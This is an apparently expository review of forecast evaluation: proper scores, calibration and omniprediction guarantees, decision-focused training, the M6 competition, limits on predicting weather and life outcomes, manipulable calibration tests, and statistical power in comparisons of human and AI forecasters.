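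Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of forecasters unranked because each is better for some users. Suppose two calibrated forecasters give the chance of heavy rain, which does €100 of damage to a site if it is uncovered. The first gives no chance on half of all days and a 40% chance on the rest. The second gives a 100% chance on a tenth of days and an 11% chance on the rest. If covering the site costs €5 a day, users pay an average of €2.50 a day with the first forecaster and €5 with the second, including any damage. If covering it costs €50, they pay €20 with the first and €15 with the second.

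Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, provide a test for users who take forecasts at face value. They use the fact that every proper score for an event is a weighted average of elementary scores, one for each cost-loss ratio θ. The elementary score is

- θ if the user protects and the event does not happen,
- 1 − θ if the user does not protect and the event happens,
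- 0 otherwise.

The elementary score is how much more the user pays than someone who knew the outcome, as a share of the possible loss. A Murphy diagram plots each forecast's average elementary score against θ. A forecast whose curve is never above another's is at least as good under every proper score, and therefore for every decision that depends on the event's probability, including decisions with more than two options. The Brier score is twice the area under the curve. The curves for A and B cross at θ = 0.3, so neither forecast is better for every user.

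Similar diagrams work for point forecasts. For a forecast of the mean, each θ represents an investor who can pay θ now for an uncertain revenue later.

Theory also shows that a forecaster who makes ideal use of some information beats anyone who has only part of it, whoever the user is. But real forecasters rarely make ideal use of what they know, and rivals often have different information. In the same simulation, Ehm and colleagues found that the curves for the climatological and unfocused forecasters crossed for the mean, the 90% quantile and the probability of a high outcome, so neither was better for every user. With real data the curves are only estimates, so one forecast may appear better for everyone by chance.

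### Guarantees for unknown users

Murphy diagrams partly meet Pinson's request for a way to show that one forecast is better for a whole class of decisions. Computer scientists have worked on the related problem of producing forecasts that are safe or useful for people whose costs the forecaster doesn't know.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows that users who have only a calibrated forecast to go on do best to treat its probabilities as correct. It therefore measures miscalibration by the most that any user could lose by trusting the forecast. Among users with €100 at stake, this is €5.50 a day for A and €10 for B. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) addresses the separate problem of estimating such a measure from limited data. However, a calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful, since a constant forecast of 0.2 is also calibrated.

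Full calibration is also slow to achieve when nothing is known about how the outcomes arise. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, replace it with a weaker requirement. They compare a user who follows the forecasts with one who knew the event's overall frequency from the start. The difference between their total losses is the first user's regret, and the U-calibration error is the largest regret under any bounded proper score. If this error grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, no user does worse on average in the long run than if they had known the frequency.

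Kleinberg and colleagues prove that optimising the Brier score alone can't guarantee better decisions. For example, forecaster A has a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 0.2, but a builder whose site costs €19.50 to cover pays €20 a day using A and €19.50 using the constant forecast.

In the worst case, total calibration error over T forecasts must grow at least as fast as T^0.528, and an established method achieves T^(2/3). The method for U-calibration achieves √T for U-calibration error. After 10,000 forecasts, T^(2/3) is about 464 and √T is 100, ignoring constant factors. The U-calibration guarantee is modest, though, because a forecaster can be U-calibrated without accounting for cloudy mornings being riskier than clear ones.

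Decision calibration weakens calibration in a different way. Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, credit the idea to Zhao and others in 2021. In the version Lu and colleagues use, forecasts must be right on average over all the occasions when they lead a user to take the same action. Forecaster B fails this test for the builder because its forecasts average 0.5 on the days the builder covers the site, but heavy rain follows on only 30% of those days. The builder is right to cover the site but overestimates how much doing so saves.

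The advantage is greatest when forecasting many quantities together. If each of ten wind farms has ten possible output levels, there are ten billion possible joint forecasts, and full calibration would require checking each one that occurs. A grid operator with two possible actions needs to check only two groups of forecasts, one for each action. The data required then grow polynomially with the number of quantities instead of exponentially, as long as the user's loss is a linear function of those quantities. Nonlinear losses, such as those of people who dislike risk, generally bring back the exponential growth, but Lu and colleagues avoid it for some loss functions common in economics.

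Users may also face forecasts that are only partly calibrated, which they cannot safely take at face value. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) studies how they should act given whatever calibration guarantee the forecast has.

### Omniprediction

The most ambitious of these guarantees is omniprediction, which Gopalan and others introduced in 2022. Unlike U-calibration, it requires the forecaster to make good use of information such as air pressure and humidity. The developer first chooses a set of benchmark rules, such as all rules that depend on a weighted sum of pressure and humidity. A forecast is an omnipredictor if, for every user in a broad class,

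average loss from acting on the forecast ≤ average loss from the best benchmark rule + ε,

where ε is a small error. The best rule may be different for the builder and the neighbour, but both can use the same forecast, and nobody has to train a new model when costs change.

Early methods relied on multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) reports that a 2023 method needed data proportional to 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the error. Minimising the loss of a single known user takes about 1/ε². Halving the error would therefore take 1,024 times as much data with the 2023 method, compared with four times as much for a single known user.

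Okoroafor and colleagues removed the need for nearly all of this extra data. They realised that a forecast's errors only need to average out on each side of every possible threshold and be unrelated to the benchmark rules, so the forecast doesn't have to be right on average at every value it takes. Their method needs about 1/ε² data points for a very broad class of losses, so serving all these users takes hardly more data than serving one.

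In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) prove that the older approach cannot be as efficient. Checking calibration requires many cases with the same forecast, which limits the number of distinct forecasts, but matching the benchmark rules requires finer distinctions. The older approach's worst-case error therefore can't shrink faster than n^(−2/5), where n is the number of observations, so halving it takes at least about 5.7 times as much data. The older methods also did worse in the paper's tests on simulated data and sales records.

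Okoroafor and colleagues' method produced partly random forecasts, so two identical cases could receive different probabilities. Gibbs and Tibshirani found an equally efficient deterministic method for proper losses. Noarov and Roth (2026) extended the result to general losses in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*.

Removing the randomness from forecasts can make them poorly calibrated. Suppose it always rains in one town and never in another. For the wet town, a forecaster randomly gives a 2/3 chance of rain two times out of three and a 1/3 chance otherwise, and does the reverse for the dry town. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because it rains after one third of the forecasts of 1/3 and two thirds of the forecasts of 2/3. But if each town always receives the same one of these two forecasts, the average calibration error is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth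 solve this problem by estimating a range for the probability in each kind of case, which is narrow for cases that appear often in the data and wide for rare ones. They restrict the random forecasts to values near these ranges before removing the randomness.

Researchers are still extending the theory. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) covers events with more than two outcomes. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) proves that, in several settings, the amount of data must grow with 1/ε², which leaves little room to reduce the data needed.

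The guarantee is only as good as the benchmark rules. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that doing as well as every possible rule amounts to learning the true probability in every case. With ten explanatory variables and no strong assumptions, halving the error in those probabilities can take 4,096 times as much data.

The guarantee may also be useless for rare events. If losses run from 0 to 1 and an event has a 0.1% chance of causing the maximum loss, a user who never takes precautions loses 0.001 on average. This is within an ε of 0.01 of the best possible result, so a forecast that never warned of the event could still satisfy the guarantee. The main results on data requirements also assume that new cases come from the same process as the old ones, so they do not cover structural breaks.

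### Training a model on the decision

A developer who knows the user's costs can train a model to minimise them directly, which is called decision-focused learning. For example, the bakery could train a model to minimise the combined cost of unsold loaves and missed sales. The model would then learn to forecast the 75% quantile of demand.

Training a model directly on its user's costs is most useful if the model is too simple to represent the truth. Suppose a model can produce only forecast A or forecast B. Training on the Brier score selects A, while training on the builder's costs selects B and saves the builder €5 a day. A model that could produce the correct forecast would give the builder the same €15 with either kind of training.

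A forecast trained on one user's costs may not suit other users. The builder's costs are the same whether the forecast for cloudy days is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.99, so training on them doesn't favour the correct probability. The neighbour would then pay more than with no forecast. If an unsold loaf cost the bakery €3 instead of €1, the bakery would need the median instead of the 75% quantile and would have to retrain the model. With a predictive distribution, it could just read off the median. Training can also be difficult because a small change in a forecast usually doesn't change the decision, so the costs often don't show which way to adjust the model.

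Weather services can't anticipate all the uses of their forecasts, as Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) point out in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*. They propose a compromise in which a neural network learns to weight a proper score, such as the CRPS, so that it agrees with the results of a particular decision. The score remains proper, and developers can use it to compare models without running the whole decision process each time. An exact match is possible only for some families of scores. For example, no permitted adjustment turns the logarithmic score into the CRPS.

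### The M6 competition

The M6 competition examined the link between forecasts and decisions with live financial data. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes twelve four-week rounds, starting in March 2022. Teams estimated the probability that each of 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds would finish in each fifth of the ranking by return. They also chose a portfolio, which the organisers judged by its return divided by its volatility. The benchmark forecast gave every asset a 20% chance of finishing in each fifth, and the benchmark portfolio held equal amounts of all 100.

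Of the 163 teams that competed from the start, 38 (23.3%) beat the benchmark forecast, 47 (28.8%) beat the benchmark portfolio and 11 (6.7%) beat both. If forecasting and investing success were unrelated, we would expect the same number to beat both, since 23.3% of 28.8% is 6.7%. Among the 138 teams with forecasts of their own, the correlation between accuracy and investment performance was 0.04.

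This is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't help investors, because the better teams differed little in accuracy. None of the 11 teams that beat both benchmarks improved on the benchmark forecast by more than 2.2%. Even the 38 teams that beat the benchmark forecast were overconfident, since outcomes they considered likely happened less often than they predicted. Many teams' portfolios also had little connection with their forecasts, and only 26 teams made a new submission in every round.

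The forecasts also did not show how the assets move together, which investors need to know to judge a portfolio's risk. The teams forecast each asset separately, so a team could have had the best possible score and still not known which combination of assets was safest.

The prizes affected the decisions too. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (2024) points out that a share of the $300,000 prize money was an incentive for extreme performance. *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) studies how teams could raise their chance of a top rank by changing how much they bet on falling prices, so that their returns differed more from their rivals'. A portfolio that makes sense for winning a prize may be a poor way to invest savings.

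### Giving people probabilities

A user can apply the cost-loss rule only if the forecast includes a probability. Murphy called leaving out uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency", because forecasters then claim more certainty than they have (quoted in Brown, *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*). Yet managers who receive prediction intervals often ignore them.

One likely reason is that people have to work out what to do from an interval. If the distribution is roughly normal, the bakery's 90% interval of 40 to 66 loaves implies that it should bake about 58. The baker has to know how to calculate this, whereas a forecast of the 75% quantile gives the answer directly.

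People also tend to prefer precise statements, even wrong ones. In 1995, Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster asked people to compare two estimates of American federal spending on education: $18 to $20 billion and $20 to $40 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion, but most people preferred the narrower estimate.

*Good probabilistic forecasters* (1996) found that people who receive probability forecasts pay close attention to whether a forecast was "correct" and especially to how extreme it was. If it rains, they might consider a forecast of a 51% chance of rain right and one of 49% wrong, although the Brier penalties are 0.24 and 0.26. Forecasters who want to please such users have a reason to exaggerate.

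The public can misunderstand probabilities as well. In 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues published a survey of people in five cities about what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three in ten days with such a forecast. Many people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area.

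Probabilities can still help the public despite these misunderstandings. In experiments that Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published in 2012, participants decided whether to salt roads before cold nights, a decision much like the builder's. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature forecast, and they trusted the forecasts more. But the experimenters had told them exactly what salting and icy roads would cost, and few people have such figures for their own decisions.

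## Limits on prediction and on testing forecasters

Better methods could correct some forecasting failures, but others come from limits that no method can overcome. It is easy to mistake the first kind for the second. Researchers once estimated that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues recall in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), but AI models now do it with about 40. The estimate applied only to the method of finding a past day that closely resembled today and copying what followed. AI models instead learn general rules for how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

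### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

In a simple chaotic system, small errors double at regular intervals. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, gave the example of an error of 1 °C that doubles every four days, reaching 4 °C after eight days and 32 °C after twenty. Better measurements always help in such a system, because each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by another four days.

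Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that there may be a limit to how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, however small the initial error. Errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the larger features. Each halving of the initial error therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added four days, the second two, the third one and so on, even near-perfect measurements could never add more than eight days. In Lorenz's model, cumulus clouds were predictable about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

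*Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Charney and others, which relied on a model whose errors doubled in five days. Errors doubled in ten days in a second model and did not grow at all in a third. Lorenz's 1969 model also left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms, and its conclusion holds only if small-scale motion contains enough energy. *On the predictability of flows with many scales* (Snyder, 2004) reports that theories of turbulence imply a fixed limit in three dimensions but not in two. A finite limit for the atmosphere is therefore a well-supported but unproven hypothesis. More realistic physics-based simulations put the limit at roughly 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

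Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge these figures. They searched for small changes to the starting conditions of the AI model GraphCast that would have made its forecasts match the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the changes cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. They fitted a smaller set of 61 forecasts to 32 days of later weather, and these stayed useful for 27.5 days.

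These forecasts were fitted to the same weather they were tested on, so their accuracy is closer to a good fit than to out-of-sample accuracy. Forecasts that Vonich and Hakim fitted to only the first 14 days remained better than ordinary ones until about day 30. But the fitting had brought GraphCast's weather on day 14 close to the real weather, and an ordinary forecast from a good starting point also has skill for a week or two. The changes to the starting conditions also partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Four days ahead, they reduced its error by 62%, but that of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%. Some of this difference arose because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data. Nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in real time.

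AI models may also be unsuitable for measuring this limit on prediction. Hassanzadeh and colleagues confirm that the models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. The models can also learn to run backwards. One that forecast usefully for 9.1 days could reconstruct the past for 6.5 days, although running the physical equations backwards makes errors grow extremely fast.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both oddities to training data that leave out the fast, small-scale motions through which errors spread. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them about seven times more accurately than one trained on the full data, but only the network trained on the full data reproduced the rapid error growth. Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. Its version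 with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps showed fast error growth and gave useful forecasts for 2.0 days. The one-hour version also has to run 24 times as often, so its errors have more chances to build up.

A long forecast inside a model without this error growth cannot show that the real atmosphere also lacks it. But these models forecast real weather very well, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not treat every disagreement with a physics-based model as a fault.

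### Predicting people's lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used the same data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The data contained 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, the best entries reduced the squared error by about 20% for grades and material hardship, and by about 5% for the other four outcomes. A 20% reduction in squared error makes the typical error only 11% smaller.

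A simple regression with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so averaging them hardly helped.

It is tempting to call this a ceiling, but Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, explain why it may not be one. They divide the expected squared error into

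variation among people with identical data + error in estimating the average for such people.

Part of the prediction error in the Fragile Families Challenge is irreducible without new data. The rest comes from imperfect learning, and it could be large with 2,121 training cases and nearly 13,000 variables, but the Challenge measured only the total error.

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data lacked. A boy they call Charles had a grade average of 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15. He had spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games, and his grades recovered when his mother made him come upstairs. No survey at age nine could have recorded this. An elderly neighbour got one girl ready for school every morning, which a survey could have recorded but did not. They found no short list of extra questions that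 would have greatly improved the predictions.

Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, estimated an upper limit on how well births can be predicted. In their competition, 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. The best model based on a survey identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did. The best model based on government registers was trained on about four million people, but its corresponding figures were only 64% and 55%. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of a model's two percentages, was 0.76 for the survey model and 0.59 for the register model.

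Births were less common in the register data, which lowers F1, but the register model also had larger errors when both models made predictions for the same people. The survey asked people whether they intended to have children, and this answer alone gave an F1 of 0.64. For this question, knowing people's intentions was more useful than having millions of extra register records, since adding people beyond about 100,000 made little difference.

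To estimate the ceiling, Sivak and colleagues simulated people for whom only age, partnership, intentions and biological chance mattered. Chance affected how quickly couples trying for a child conceived, whether pregnancies ended early and whether contraception failed. A model given everything except the chance outcomes reached an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The true ceiling is probably lower, because the simulation leaves out other kinds of chance, such as an unexpected separation. So it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.76 and 0.86 a better method could close.

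### How much the data can reveal

Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, offers a general definition of such ceilings. The forecastability of a quantity Y at horizon h, given the information I that the forecaster has at time t, is

F(h) = H(Yₜ₊ₕ) − H(Yₜ₊ₕ | Iₜ).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows only the long-run distribution, and the second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who uses the information perfectly. The difference equals the largest possible improvement in the expected logarithmic score. Catt credits this identity to DelSole (2004), who studied climate, and works out what it implies for forecasters.

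For a series with normally distributed shocks in which a share φ of each deviation survives to the next period, forecastability h periods ahead is −½ ln(1 − φ²ʰ). With φ = 0.8, as in the earlier example of a shifting mean, it is 0.51 one period ahead, 0.06 five periods ahead and 0.002 twelve periods ahead. At one period, the best possible forecast gives the actual outcome about 67% more probability density than the long-run distribution does, on a geometric average. At twelve periods the advantage is 0.2%, and no model can increase it.

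Forecastability does not always fall steadily as the forecast horizon lengthens. In one of Catt's examples, a monthly series with a yearly pattern, forecastability from the latest value is 0.14 one month ahead, almost zero six months ahead and 0.49 a year ahead.

The limit depends on the information the forecaster has, so a shop may raise it by adding its promotion schedule to its sales history. The equality is exact only for the logarithmic score, though a value near zero implies that little improvement is possible under many other scores. A single profile for all dates requires a stationary process, so an estimate made before a structural break can be useless afterwards.

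In practice, the main difficulty is estimating forecastability from data. Catt considers the estimates most reliable with at least 200 observations and no more than three past values as predictors. With richer information, estimating forecastability can become as hard as making the forecast. Still, in a companion study of more than 42,000 series, higher estimated forecastability was associated with lower forecast errors at five of the six data frequencies.

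### How to pass a test without knowing anything

Tests of forecasters also have limits. If wet and dry days alternate, someone who always announces a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but useless, since anyone who notices the pattern can predict every day correctly. A forecaster can even be calibrated without knowing how often it rains, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days.

No deterministic forecaster can be calibrated against every possible sequence of outcomes, a result that *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) credits to Dawid and Oakes, writing in the 1980s. An adversary who controls the weather and knows the forecasting rule can keep the day dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more, and make it rain otherwise. It then never rains after high forecasts and always rains after low ones, so every forecast is at least 50 percentage points from the actual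 frequency. A government that prevents an outbreak whenever forecasters call it likely has much the same effect.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated even against an adversary who chooses the weather, provided the adversary has to choose before seeing that day's forecast. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that many journals rejected their paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". The paper was published in 1998, seven years after they first circulated it.

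One method uses only forecasts of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and records whether rain has followed each of them too often or too seldom. Rain cannot follow a 0% forecast too seldom or a 100% forecast too often. Therefore, either some forecast must have an exactly correct record, or rain must have followed one forecast too often and the next higher one too seldom.

Suppose it has rained on 3 more days than predicted after forecasts of 40%, and on 6 fewer than predicted after forecasts of 50%. The sum of the squared discrepancies is 9 + 36 = 45. The forecaster now announces 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3. The sum rises on average to 45.7 if the day is wet and 45.6 if it is dry, so the adversary's choice hardly matters. Randomising in this way every day keeps the long-run calibration error to roughly the distance between neighbouring forecasts, and a finer scale makes it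 smaller.

Hart gives a shorter proof from game theory. If the forecaster knew the adversary's strategy, they could announce the true chance of rain each day and be calibrated. By the minimax theorem, a player in a finite game of this kind who has a good reply to every known strategy also has one randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them. The proof also shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N. That is 1,000 days for an error of ten percentage points, and a million days, or more than 2,700 years, for one point.

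The same reasoning applies to far more than calibration. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni showed that if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is almost certain to pass a test of fixed length, an ignorant forecaster can pass it with the same near-certainty by randomising. In 2008, Eran Shmaya extended the result to infinite sequences of daily forecasts for all Borel tests, a broad class that includes any test people would use in practice.

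A tester can do better by requiring a complete theory in advance, including the probabilities the forecaster would give after events that may never happen. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, used this requirement to construct a test that ignorant forecasters cannot be confident of passing. But Sandroni's earlier result covers every test of fixed length, so an ignorant forecaster can still delay failure until after any date chosen beforehand.

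Comparing forecasters with one another avoids much of the problem. In 2008, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. Suppose rainy and dry days alternate, and an informed forecaster says 100% and 0% in turn while an ignorant one always says 50%. It always rains on the days when the informed forecaster says 100%, so the ignorant forecaster's 50% is miscalibrated on those days. A proper score also distinguishes the two, since the informed forecaster's average Brier score is 0 and the ignorant one's is 0.25.

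Scores can still be used in everyday practice, but these results mean that a good calibration record alone is weak evidence of knowledge, especially if the forecaster knew the test. Comparing forecasters also requires a well-informed competitor, because one forecaster will come first even if all of them are ignorant.

### Telling skill from luck

The better forecaster can also lose by chance. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% probability to events that happen 70% of the time, and another gives the same events 60%. The better forecaster's Brier score is lower by 0.07 when the event happens and higher by 0.13 when it does not. The advantage per question averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

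The Diebold–Mariano test divides the average difference in score by its standard error:

DM = average difference ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √n),

where n is the number of questions. If the forecasters are equally good, DM is beyond ±1.96 only about 5% of the time in large samples. With an average difference of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a hundred questions give an expected DM of 1. The test then detects the better forecaster only about 17% of the time, and the worse one has the better average score about 16% of the time.

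Detecting the difference 80% of the time requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 780

independent questions. A difference half as large requires four times as many.

Questions are often not independent, and in a time series one day's difference in scores may resemble the next day's. The Diebold–Mariano test allows for this by including the covariances between nearby differences when it calculates the standard error. If questions come in groups of ten that depend on the same event, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 5.5 times as large. The number of questions needed then rises from 780 to about 4,300.

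Few comparisons of people and AI systems are this large. The superforecasters' result on ForecastBench rests on 57 market questions. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a comparison on that many questions would reliably detect only differences of about 0.037 or more. To show that people and AI systems are equally accurate, organisers would have to state the largest difference they consider unimportant and show that the data rule out anything larger.

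Choosing the forecaster with the best score favours those who were lucky. If 100 equally skilled forecasters answer 100 questions and their average scores vary independently with a standard error of 0.01, the best will typically beat the group's average by 0.025. The Diebold–Mariano test assumes that the two forecasters were chosen before their scores were known, so testing the winner of a large tournament requires a new set of questions.

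### Questions that nobody can score soon

It is hard to collect hundreds of independent outcomes for forecasts that take decades to resolve. In 2023, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on proliferation but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened. The researchers had chosen subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, so the results are probably weak evidence about faster-moving subjects.

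Forecasters can sometimes break a distant question into nearer ones. They can use a method called conditional trees to look for early events that would change a long-range forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute tried it in 2022 and 2023, in interviews with 24 people about risks from advanced AI. Suppose someone gives a disaster a 10% chance, but would raise this to 30% if a warning sign appeared, and gives the sign a 20% chance of appearing. To be consistent, they must lower the chance of disaster to 5% if the sign does not appear, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Checking whether many such signs appear can test forecasts like the 20%, but forecasts like the 30% and the 5% cannot be tested until much later.

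Other proposals score forecasts without using outcomes. Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Tetlock and others proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same. But a forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely, and expects the other group's median to be 60%, does best by reporting 60%. The method therefore discourages people from using knowledge that others lack, and it cannot detect a mistake that both groups share.

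Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser developed in 2005, uses one person's report to predict another's. Suppose two inspectors examine the same dam. An inspector who finds it unsafe should see an 80% chance that the other will call it unsafe too, and one who finds it safe should see a 30% chance. The organiser converts each report into the matching probability and gives it a Brier score against the other inspector's report. If the other inspector is honest, one who finds the dam unsafe expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying so and 0.41 for calling it safe. But if both agree to say "unsafe" every time without looking, each inspector's penalty is only 0.04.

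Conditional questions have outcomes only if the condition comes true. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems were still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, and the institute was preparing a new test.

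Even a correct conditional forecast may not measure the causal effect a policymaker cares about. Suppose half of all elections take place in a recession. The opposition wins 80% of those and 20% of the others. The chance of a recession the following year is 70% if there is one now and 20% if not, whoever wins. A correct forecaster then gives a 60% chance of recession if the opposition wins and 30% if it loses, although the election result has no effect on the economy. Making separate forecasts for each current state of the economy would remove this difference. Ten such yes-or-no background conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but feasible for an AI system. Any common cause that the forecaster overlooks will still distort the answer.

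The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can replay a saved game many times, with and without a change to one decision, to get the distribution of outcomes in each case. Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast. The experiment depends on the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions being similar in the game and the real world, which is an assumption.

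People and AI systems both struggle to forecast unprecedented events. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. He cites this as an example of how they underestimate AI progress every year. A single underestimate is compatible with good calibration, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same error across 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

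These misses all depend on how fast AI advanced in one period, so they provide much less evidence than misses on the same number of independent questions would. Company leaders would also have looked accurate in those months if they always predicted rapid progress.
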